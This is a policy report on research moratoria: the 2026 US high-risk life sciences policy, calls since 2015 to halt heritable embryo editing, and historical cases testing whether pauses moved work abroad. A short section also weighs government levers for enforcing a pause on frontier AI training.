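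### Vague, chilling or overdue

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), who has campaigned against such experiments for years, considers it overdue. He notes that it rules out work like the ferret experiments of 2011 and the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus. He also likes the requirement that scientists assess risks before applying, because it gives them time to think.

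The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions are broad and the penalties high, and predicted that the policy would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It also found the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

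Wain-Hobson replies that a National Research Council committee proposed seven very similar categories in 2004. But that committee used its list to select experiments for review and discussion, and categories that are clear enough for that purpose can still be too vague to decide who loses five years of funding. The department that oversees NIH calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but the standard depends on whether a risk is "substantial" or merely "non-trivial", and the policy doesn't quantify either term.

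The MERS experiments that the 2014 pause first stopped and then exempted show the difficulty. Adapting the virus to mice changes the species it infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the work is prohibited then depends on whether it could have serious consequences for society. Reviewers may weigh its value for vaccines and drugs against those consequences, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree. A scientist who faces a five-year exclusion for guessing wrong may prefer to study something else, and nobody will be able to count how many proposals go unwritten for this reason.

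Bhattacharya compared the policy to the physicist Enrico Fermi's caution before the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, saying that Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero. Biologists cannot do a similar calculation for an altered virus, and even the long risk study of the 2014–17 pause did not produce a numerical limit.

Other critics think the policy permits too much. Jon Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, objects that "potential" research can still get money and that scientists may design new biological agents on a computer. His first objection overlooks that the board must find that a project is not the prohibited kind. The second is stronger, because a published design could help someone who does not depend on federal grants to make the agent. The White House plans to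 have an interagency group monitor the use of AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

### The missing guidance

Publishing the policy did not lift the suspensions of 2025. NIH told scientists in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The government's deadlines, counted from 20 July, were 18 October for setting up the review board and 17 November for sending universities guidance and publishing its list of foreign entities of concern.

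Whether it met those dates is unclear, and no new NIH requirements had come to light by late November 2026. The policy gives agencies a separate 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their own operations. The suspension could therefore continue into 2027 even if every agency keeps to the schedule. Projects stopped in July 2025 would then have been suspended for at least a year and a half.

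NIH is meanwhile preparing to replace the 1976 Guidelines. Its draft, opened for public comment in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the rules from recombinant DNA to all biohazards in biomedical laboratories. Each institution would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years. NIH would still enforce the rules by making compliance a condition of its grants.

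### Public levers over AI developers

A condition on research grants would stop few, if any, frontier training runs. The companies that train the most capable models get their money from investors and customers, and own their data centres or rent them from other companies. To enforce an AI pause in a similar way, a government would have to control something else those developers need.

One possibility is for government agencies that buy AI services to require suppliers to certify that they are not carrying out training runs above a set amount of compute. The False Claims Act applies to contractors as well as universities, so a false certificate would be expensive. But a developer that expected its next model to earn more than the government pays would have little financial reason to accept the condition, and could give up the contract instead.

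The government could go further and blacklist a developer that refused. The Pentagon already keeps a list of Chinese military companies from which it may not buy, even through third parties. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec joined the list on 8 June 2026, sued three days later and won a preliminary injunction on 7 August, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The Pentagon removed the company but can list it again. If a Chinese company could get its listing suspended within two months, an American AI developer could presumably do at least as well. A scientist denied a new NIH grant has much weaker grounds to sue.

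Access to compute is in principle a stronger means of enforcement, because no one can train a frontier model without a very large number of chips. But conditions on the use of government supercomputers would mostly affect academics. The government could include limits in the lease of a developer that built on federal land, but they would apply only to that site. On private land, an official who approves a power line usually has no authority over what computing the electricity is used for.

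Export licences apply to chips sent abroad, whereas the research funding ban falls mainly on American scientists. American companies need permission to ship the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, and a licence can include conditions on how the buyer uses them. Licensing could tightly restrict foreign developers that rely on American chips, as well as American developers' data centres in those countries. But a company that buys and uses chips in the United States needs no export licence, so a pause enforced only through licences would not restrict American developers at home.

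Since January 2025, US rules have also restricted private investment in AI, prohibiting some American investments in Chinese AI companies and requiring investors to report others. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the prohibition starts at 10²⁴ operations, according to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026), so US rules already use training compute as a legal threshold. The rules cover private investment, which frontier developers depend on, but they apply only to companies linked to China and took effect almost 17 months after the executive order that set up the programme.

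Of these levers, procurement is the easiest to use against American developers and the easiest for them to avoid. Several levers together could make defying a pause expensive, particularly for a company that wanted federal contracts and foreign data centres. The company would still be less constrained than a university laboratory, which may have to close if it loses its grants. The government would probably need a new law to stop privately funded training runs inside the United States, as it concluded it would for privately funded biology.

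## Calls for a moratorium on heritable germline editing since 2015

Since 2015, scientists have repeatedly called for a halt to pregnancies begun with gene-edited embryos. Governments have never agreed on a global moratorium, but about 70 countries have rules against the practice. The only publicly known breach of the scientists' consensus came in 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited.

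### Three uses of the same tools

The calls followed the invention of CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme that researchers can direct to cut DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or take up a new sequence.

Doctors use gene editing on patients' body (somatic) cells. US regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. But treated patients can still pass the faulty gene to their children (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). This is one reason for the interest in editing embryos.

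Researchers also edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Countries that allow this work usually require it to stop within 14 days of the embryo's creation. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) calls this research "germline genome editing" and uses "heritable genome editing" only for transferring an edited embryo to a uterus. Many other writers use "germline editing" for both, which makes some calls for a moratorium sound broader than they were.

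### The calls of 2015

In early 2015, rumours circulated that somebody had already edited human embryos. In *Nature* on 12 March, Edward Lanphier, chairman of the industry group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors asked scientists not to do so, even for research. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reports that they feared a public outcry could hold back treatments for patients. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification* describes their call for a voluntary moratorium among scientists as the strongest proposal of that spring.

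A week later, 18 scientists, lawyers and ethicists published a milder appeal in *Science*, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015). They recommended that scientists "strongly discourage" any attempt at a pregnancy, even in countries that might permit one, while society discussed the implications. They also wanted more laboratory research on how accurately CRISPR works. They did not use the word "moratorium" or set a date for reconsidering. David Baltimore and Paul Berg had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Some of their co-authors, including Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, disclosed that they had founded gene-editing companies.

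Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China confirmed the rumours that year by publishing an experiment in which they tried to edit the gene whose mutations cause beta-thalassaemia. They used embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop into babies. Zou and colleagues write that most Western scientists disapproved, though George Daley of Harvard pointed out that Huang had respected the 14-day limit. Other groups published more than ten papers on similar work within five years, so the halt to embryo research that Lanphier wanted did not happen.

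In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, partly modelled on Asilomar. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. They thought existing regulators could handle the editing of body cells. Clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until two conditions were met:

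- Researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness.
- There was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

This fits the definition of a moratorium because it names an activity to stop and conditions for resuming it. But the organisers spoke only for themselves and did not explain how anyone would recognise a societal consensus.

### The 2017 report and He Jiankui's experiment

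In February 2017 a committee of the US academies went further in describing when heritable editing might be acceptable. It wanted more research first, then tightly controlled trials aimed at preventing serious diseases and disabilities, not at enhancement. Alta Charo, the committee's co-chair, said the technique was not ready but might one day be safe enough to attempt, according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). The committee did not call for a moratorium or a prohibition.

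The geneticist George Church thought the committee's wording was broad enough to include things that many people consider enhancement. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society doubted that treatment could be kept separate from enhancement. The committee conceded that the two could be hard to distinguish, since a method for preventing muscular dystrophy might also make healthy people stronger.

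He Jiankui made his announcement in November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong. He had used CRISPR to alter the CCR5 gene in embryos from a couple in which the father had HIV, to make the children resistant to the virus. An ethics committee at his institution had failed to follow the regulations. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the summit's organisers, chaired by Baltimore, called the experiment irresponsible and criticised its weak medical justification, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the people involved.

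In the same statement, the organisers said that clinical trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. They had required broad societal consensus in 2015, but in 2018 they asked for "attention to societal effects" and expected public acceptance to vary between countries. A scientist could conclude that the organisers condemned one experiment but were inviting researchers to prepare better ones.

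In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. His crime was practising medicine without a licence, because Chinese criminal law at the time did not specifically forbid implanting an edited embryo.

### The five-year proposal of 2019

On 13 March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Eric Lander, director of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and two pioneers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. The group proposed that governments pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) quotes them as saying that five years "might be appropriate".

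After that, each country could permit a particular use if there had been a thorough international debate, a well-informed judgement that the use was justified, and a consensus in society. The proposal covered implanting edited embryos and using edited eggs or sperm to create a child, but not laboratory studies or the treatment of body cells (Getz and Dellaire, 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*).

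Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* reports that NIH, the US academies and the Royal Society supported the call for a moratorium. The Transmitter noted that compliance would have been voluntary and that the proposal contained no explicit penalties.

### Why some scientists refused the word

Several prominent scientists opposed edited pregnancies at that stage but did not want a moratorium. Doudna told reporters that she preferred "strict regulation that precludes use" until scientists and society had resolved the issues. She saw a moratorium as indefinite and as offering no route to responsible use, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Baltimore, Daley and Church objected that nobody could enforce a moratorium and that it was unclear how long it should last or who could end it.

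The proposal suggested how long the moratorium should last and left each country to decide for itself afterwards, so Doudna's complaint about an indefinite halt applies better to the summit statements, which set no date. Lander and his co-authors also wrote that "no outcomes should be foreclosed". The two sides agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy using germline editing yet and that doing so might be acceptable one day. They disagreed mainly about whether a formal pause would help.

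The objection about enforcement is stronger. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who thought a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, because he worked in secret and had already defied a clear scientific consensus. Supporters could reply that other people, including some Western scientists, knew about his plans, and that a pledge by governments would have given them a clearer duty to report him. Nobody can test this, but the scientists who kept quiet presumably knew the 2015 summit's position and still did not report him.

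Doudna told Scientific American in 2019 that the time for a moratorium had passed. She wanted international requirements instead, with consequences for anyone who broke them. These would be tougher than a voluntary pledge but harder to establish, because governments would have to agree on them and write them into law.

Another objection is that existing law makes a moratorium unnecessary. Baltimore and his co-authors noted in 2015 that countries with advanced biological research already prohibited or tightly regulated heritable editing. But China was a leading country in gene editing, and its prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui under a general law on medical licences. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 18 countries which found that most banned clinical use, but some of the bans had exceptions and other rules were vague.

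Kaan and colleagues make the most detailed case against a moratorium. They argue that anyone drafting one would have to specify what it covers, its legal basis, and the date or event that ends it. Countries could refuse to join, and researchers might move to those that did. Scientists in neighbouring fields might also give up useful work to avoid extra paperwork or public suspicion. Kaan and colleagues define a moratorium as a temporary suspension of something otherwise permitted, so it fits poorly in a country that already bans heritable germline editing. People there might take the moratorium's end date as a promise to legalise it.

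They would rather have scientists, doctors and ethicists develop shared norms that change with the evidence. Journals, universities, funders and fertility clinics would enforce these norms by refusing to publish, pay for or offer unethical work. This could be quicker than negotiating a treaty, and researchers who need grants and publications would have a reason to comply, though a self-funded private company would need them much less.

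### Reports after 2019

The academies responded to He Jiankui's experiment by setting up a commission with members from ten countries. In 2020 the commission published 11 recommendations for overseeing a possible move into clinical use, and it favoured more laboratory research on embryos. The World Health Organization (WHO) formed its own committee in December 2018. The committee asked for an international registry of gene-editing studies, and for journals to reject unregistered work and funders to require registration. In 2021 it published a broader plan for governing the technology.

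None of these bodies thought it was time to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and the organisers of a third summit, in March 2023, agreed. But their attention had shifted to the conditions under which heritable editing might begin. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved the practice from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which, in the terms of the earlier debate, replaced a ban with a moratorium.

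### What national laws forbid

Zou and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey of national policies, which found that 70 countries had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Eleven countries allowed laboratory editing of embryos, 19 explicitly prohibited it and 56 had no clear policy on it.

Journalists still used the figure of 70 in 2026, sometimes as a count of laws. But the survey covered policies, which can include guidelines that are easier to change or ignore than statutes. In 2015, the Center for Genetics and Society had cited more than 40 countries with prohibitions. The survey's higher figure may reflect new rules, a wider count or both. Well over half of the world's countries had no clear rule against pregnancies with edited embryos in 2020, although many of them probably had few laboratories able to attempt one.

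The main international treaty on the subject is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, long before CRISPR. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The prohibition has no end date, and it binds only the roughly 30 European states that have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not ratified it and rely on their own laws.

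China tightened its rules after the scandal. Its civil code and amended criminal law now prohibit implanting edited human embryos in people or animals. South Africa's health department was more encouraging in its May 2024 guidelines, but Zou and colleagues still found no country that had officially endorsed a clinical trial.

### The US budget rule

In the United States, the main barrier is a condition on the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The condition first appeared in a House spending bill in June 2015 (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*), and Congress adopted it that December.

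Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The budget rule forbids the agency to spend money on receiving such an application if the research involves a human embryo "intentionally created or modified" to carry a heritable genetic change, and it bars any such application from taking effect. The FDA therefore cannot consider a trial of heritable editing, however strong the evidence for it, and no clinic can lawfully start one.

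The rule does not make it a crime to edit an embryo. Researchers can do so in the laboratory with private money, and in most states with state money, if they do not start a pregnancy. The rule also does not restrict the treatment of patients who have already been born, a point stressed in 2015 by a vice-president of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group that supports the rule. But its wording covers more than CRISPR and seems to include mitochondrial transfer, which replaces a small part of an embryo's genetic material and which Britain approved in 2015.

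Unlike the conditions on NIH grants, the budget rule binds companies that do not seek public money. Congress withheld funds from the regulator whose permission these companies need, so they cannot avoid the rule inside the United States by raising private money.

The rule's weakness is that Congress has to renew it every year. Almost all the money in the spending act for the 2026 budget year lapses at the end of that year (U.S. Congress, 2026), and a condition on the money lapses with it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed a bill with the same prohibition for 2027 on 4 June 2026, but the House cannot renew the rule on its own. If Congress left the condition out, the FDA could consider applications again but would not have to approve any.

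### The ten-year call and the new companies

On 27 May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Bruce Levine, a former ISCT president, said that the tools to make the practice safe did not exist and would not for at least ten years, according to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025).

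The organisations asked for stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorised work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. These measures address some of the complaints made in 2019 about enforcement, but other people would have to carry them out. Many of the alliance's more than 400 members develop treatments for body cells, which the moratorium would not cover. They gave up little by supporting it, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business.

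| Call | Embryo research | Pregnancies | Treating body cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and co-authors, March 2015 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Baltimore and colleagues, March 2015 | Continue | Strongly discourage | Continue |
| Washington summit, December 2015 | Continue | Stop until safe and widely accepted | Continue |
| Lander and co-authors, March 2019 | Continue | Stop for about five years, then decide by country | Continue |
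| Three organisations, May 2025 | Not the target | Stop for ten years | Continue |

By November 2025 the three organisations were worried about companies that wanted to develop heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium and added conditions: effective governance, a compelling medical reason, and safety data across several generations, first from other primates. Since monkeys take years to mature, collecting those data could take longer than the moratorium.

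Reports in 2025 named three companies working on heritable germline editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Private investors, including Silicon Valley venture capitalists, are funding this work.

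Origin takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests whether its editing tools can correct harmful mutations. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Tie says she hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the budget rule. She says she only wants to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, does not believe the companies' stated aims and thinks their real business is improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, fears that Origin is giving families false hope and that a mistake made in haste could set the field back.

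Part of the dispute is whether families need heritable editing. One couple who invested in Origin also donated three embryos. The woman has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that usually leads to bowel cancer if untreated. Each child she conceives has about a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so the couple can use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo without it. They obtained one healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy. David Barrett, who heads the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, sees no compelling medical need for heritable editing. Screening offers most such couples an alternative, but it may leave them with very few embryos to try.

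The technical case against editing embryos has also weakened. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and studies in human embryos found that this could cause large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method called base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In two studies published in 2026, researchers used it on very early human embryos with unprecedented precision, Hunt reports. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the work, said she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thought it might become possible.

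An edit that is precise at its target could still be unsafe. It may reach only some of an embryo's cells, so the child could still develop the disease, and a change that is harmless in one person might have other effects in a descendant. Researchers would have to follow children for decades to learn whether the edits were safe. Laboratory results also do not bring societal consensus any closer.

### Whether there was ever a moratorium

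Lander and his co-authors proposed a five-year international moratorium after He Jiankui's experiment, but there is no sign that governments ever adopted it. It had no participants and no starting date. Some scholars nevertheless write as if such a moratorium had taken effect. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, an ethics paper from 2024, describes a five-year international moratorium that followed the experiment and was about to expire.

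The existing constraints on heritable germline editing are a set of national bans, one regional treaty and a widely shared professional judgement that edited pregnancies are premature. That judgement did not stop He Jiankui. It also did little to stop laboratory research on embryos, which Lanphier's group opposed in 2015 and which most countries did not prohibit. This suggests that law has mattered more than appeals by scientists, but the comparison is imperfect because the other calls of 2015 encouraged laboratory research.

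Later cases also suggest that the law has restrained heritable editing. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said after the scandal that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get approval from the Russian authorities and had not gone ahead. Origin is trying to change the American rule, a sign that it cannot simply ignore it. He Jiankui's prison sentence probably discouraged others as well.

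The laws have held partly because few doctors had a good reason to risk prosecution while editing could destroy a chromosome and most couples could choose an unaffected embryo. If further studies show that base editing is safe, legislators will have to defend the bans against families with a stronger medical case than He Jiankui's patients had.

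## Whether pauses moved the work to other countries and private actors

A common objection to pauses is that the work will go ahead somewhere else. In one clear case from the history of recombinant DNA, American rules led a Harvard team to take its insulin experiments to Britain in 1978. In the other cases people cite, the work was already planned before the halt, or the evidence does not establish that the halt moved it.

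### How to test for displacement

Work done elsewhere during a pause counts as displacement only if the pause caused it. The cause is the hardest part to prove, since a foreign laboratory that runs similar experiments during a halt may have intended to do so anyway. The share of the stopped work that a halt displaces is

d = (E₁ − E₀) ÷ R,

where R is the amount of work the halt stops, E₁ is the amount that others do elsewhere in the meantime, and E₀ is the amount they would have done without the halt. Suppose a halt stops 10 experiments, and foreign laboratories do 12 when they would otherwise have done 8. Then d is 0.4, and the halt has still prevented six experiments. The share can also be negative, if laboratories abroad join the halt or lose funding because of it.

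Nobody can observe E₀, but some evidence helps to estimate it. If the foreign project had approval and a schedule before anyone proposed the halt, the halt did not cause it. The case for displacement is strongest when the same team does the same experiment in a new place and says at the time that the halt is the reason. Whether the work returned to the original country after the halt ended is also useful evidence.

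By this standard, displacement is shown if records link a particular move with the pause. It is plausible if people had a motive and an opportunity to move but another explanation also fits, or if they only considered moving. Otherwise it is unsupported.

Countries and private actors that are outside a pause and would have done the work anyway can still defeat its purpose. Closing loopholes will not stop them, so they have to be persuaded to join.

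### France's first nuclear test

France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were observing their moratorium. The dates suggest that the moratorium had little to do with the French test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 1956 | France's armed forces minister and atomic energy commission agree to arrange a test |
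| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces that it will stop testing |
| 11 April 1958 | Prime Minister Félix Gaillard orders the manufacture and testing of a device |
| 22 July 1958 | France schedules the test for the first quarter of 1960 |
| 22 August 1958 | Eisenhower offers to suspend American tests |
| Early November 1958 | The three-power halt begins |
| 13 February 1960 | France carries out the test |

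Gaillard signed his order 11 days after the Soviet announcement, but he had already decided in principle at the beginning of 1958, according to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. Nuclear Weapon Archive traces the project to France's distrust of its allies, which had grown by late 1956. France wanted its own weapon, which American or Soviet tests could not have provided.

France's first nuclear test does not support the claim that the testing moratorium moved work to other countries. The moratorium might have hurried France, since a permanent ban would have made a first test harder to justify, but there is no sign of haste. France tested in the quarter it had chosen before Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The moratorium may even have made the test more awkward. *Britain's Safety Arguments*, a history of the test and African decolonisation, lists the moratorium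 among the international trends that France was defying.

### The race to clone insulin

In the late 1970s, several American groups were trying to make bacteria produce insulin. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard started with the rat gene. The group worked in MIT's P3 laboratory for about a year because Harvard's was unfinished, and by July 1978 its bacteria were making rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, as The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. Moving to MIT didn't free the group from any rules, since both universities were in Cambridge.

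Yi writes that the human insulin experiment needed a P4 laboratory, which Cambridge did not allow. In August 1978 Gilbert took a group of students and young researchers to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls flying over with the materials for an entire laboratory. The researchers changed their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case they had to sterilise the building.

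After a month, the researchers had failed. Dried rat DNA on a glass tube or a gel plate had apparently contaminated the human material, so they obtained the code for rat insulin, which they had already cloned. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) reported that they planned to try again in England in January with clean glassware.

Chira wrote that the experiment was possible only in Britain because the regulations there were less strict. Gilbert emphasises access to P4 laboratories. Both explanations attribute the trip to American restrictions, and one dates from that autumn, so they show that the restrictions moved the work to Britain.

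The team went abroad because of containment rules that came after the research moratorium had ended in 1975, so the example does not show that the moratorium itself moved work to another country. The team also worked under the kind of containment that the NIH Guidelines required, so the move did not lead to the careless experimentation that people usually fear when research is displaced.

Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, avoided the P4 requirement by using a gene built from scratch. The strict rules for human DNA existed mainly because a natural fragment might carry unknown viral genes. A synthetic gene avoided that risk because it contained only the sequence the chemists had chosen. Yi argues that Boyer took this route because he had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Boyer hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the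 City of Hope hospital in California to build the gene. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

But Riggs and Itakura were already interested in artificial genes. They had been considering one for another hormone, somatostatin, since 1975, and were writing an application for NIH money when Boyer first suggested that they work together on insulin. They also saw a scientific advantage in artificial genes, because several three-letter "words" of DNA can specify the same building block of a protein, and chemists could choose the ones that bacteria use most often.

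The scientists agreed to work with Genentech before they learned that NIH had turned down their application. The private money therefore came from an investor who saw a business opportunity, and there is little sign that anyone was trying to evade a pause. Boyer also did much of the early work in his university laboratory, which had to follow the NIH Guidelines.

Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that its bacteria carried a human insulin gene, according to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*. The announcement came only weeks after Gilbert's trip. Yi thinks the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

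The rules plausibly helped move the work to Genentech, but the scientists had other reasons for the method and the funding. Even if the rules were decisive, the artificial gene did not carry the unknown viral genes that they were meant to contain, which is a good result for a safety rule, although it looks like evasion. The drug company Eli Lilly, which signed a contract with Genentech, later got permission from NIH's advisory committee to grow the bacteria in 150-litre batches, although it did not have to ask.

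### Coronavirus research in Wuhan

The claim that the 2014 funding pause drove risky research to China usually refers to an NIH grant to study the danger from bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth Alliance, the New York nonprofit that held the grant, passed $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*.

NIH added a special condition to EcoHealth's awards that required it to notify NIH immediately if a virus grew faster than a specified benchmark in an experiment (described by the advocacy group Empower Oversight, 2023). According to an HHS Office of Inspector General audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), NIH gave EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply.

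The Intercept (2023) reported that EcoHealth submitted its fifth-year progress report in August 2021, though it was due in September 2019. The report contained an unexpected result that NIH thought EcoHealth should have disclosed at once. EcoHealth denies that the experiment showed enhanced growth and that the report was late. The auditors found that somebody had started the submission in July 2019, but they had no evidence that the whole report was uploaded then. They did not judge the science.

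The auditors also blamed NIH, which did not follow up on the missing report for nearly two years and so missed chances to act sooner. They recommended that NIH check whether its staff followed a policy of referring doubtful projects for outside review. The audit covered three awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million and found $89,171 in improper costs, which EcoHealth repaid.

Whether the research was "gain of function" depends partly on the definition. A virus that grows faster has gained a function in the broad sense, but the 2014 pause named only influenza, MERS and SARS viruses, which left room to argue about whether it covered bat relatives of SARS. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that under the 2017 framework, the enhanced pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and to cause serious disease in people. NIH decided that it could not reasonably expect the Wuhan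 research to produce such a pathogen, so it did not refer the project. One surprising result strengthens the case for an outside opinion, though it does not prove that NIH should have expected it.

The evidence for displacement is weak. The grant's fifth-year report was due in September 2019, so the grant must have begun by September 2014, a month before the pause. The unexpected result appeared in that report, and most of the fifth year came after NIH had lifted the pause. Moving an experiment to Wuhan on the same grant would not have avoided the pause, because it applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it. Epstein points out that the pause covered every US agency, so researchers could not get funding from another agency either.

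The claim that the pause moved research to Wuhan is unsupported. Showing displacement would require an experiment that the pause stopped in one laboratory and that then went ahead in Wuhan, probably with Chinese funding. The audit describes poor monitoring of research that was already under way, a serious failure that became harder to correct once the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating.

The auditors examined how NIH and EcoHealth managed the grants and did not try to determine the origin of COVID-19, which remains unsettled. Knowing the origin would not show whether the funding pause had moved any research to China.

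### Bird flu laboratories abroad

The American funding pause reduced research in the Netherlands rather than moving more of it there. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam depended partly on NIH money, and NIH ordered it to stop the affected work.

It is unclear whether Fouchier or other foreign scientists did similar experiments with European or Asian money between 2014 and 2017. A working group of European academies studied the subject during those years. Fears and ter Meulen (2015), in *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?*, report that it stressed the need for proper safeguards and policies. Europeans were therefore discussing the conditions for such research while the Americans had paused it, but this does not show that they had taken over the American projects.

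The voluntary pause of 2012 gave researchers even less opportunity to move work elsewhere, because the Dutch and Japanese laboratories also took part. When it ended, US-funded projects had to wait about another month for the American rules, too short a time for much work to move.

A better test would be to count experiments on the airborne spread of bird flu, by country and funder, before, during and after each pause. A rise abroad during the American halt, followed by a fall once it ended, would suggest that the halt had moved work to other countries. Without such evidence, the claim that the pauses moved the work elsewhere is unsupported.

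### Plans to edit embryos abroad

Patients and clinics have a more obvious reason to move when a country bans a treatment. Martin Cline ran unapproved trials abroad in 1980. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the US academies' 2017 committee, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". The US budget rule gives companies an incentive to run their trials abroad.

The San Francisco company Preventive, which had raised $30 million, considered doing its early research in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Slovenian website Bibaleze, which cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Independent. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company had no current plans to implant an embryo and would publish its safety results before considering clinical trials.

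Nothing public suggests that these plans have led to a pregnancy. In late September 2026, NPR still described Preventive as a San Francisco company doing laboratory research, and Origin Genomics was working in New York. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, also hopes to persuade regulators in other countries to allow embryo editing. Since the budget rule does not stop laboratory work, companies have little reason to leave the United States until they want to start a pregnancy.

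The US rule could plausibly push embryo editing abroad, because at least one company has considered a foreign site and the rule would block its eventual product at home. He Jiankui worked in China, his own country, so his case is not an example of displacement. The evidence would be stronger if an American company signed an agreement with a foreign clinic to implant embryos that it could not legally implant in the United States.

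### What limits displacement

Work that needs a scarce facility can move during a halt only if someone outside the halt has such a facility and will share it. Britain depended on the American nuclear test site in Nevada, so the American halt of 1992 stopped British tests too. Gilbert could move his work because a friendly country had a suitable laboratory and was willing to admit him.

Embryo editing needs much less equipment. Fertility clinics are common, and in vitro fertilisation accounted for 2.6 percent of American births in 2023, according to Undark. In 2024, before he co-founded Preventive, Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Skilled embryologists are harder to find than equipment, but they can travel.

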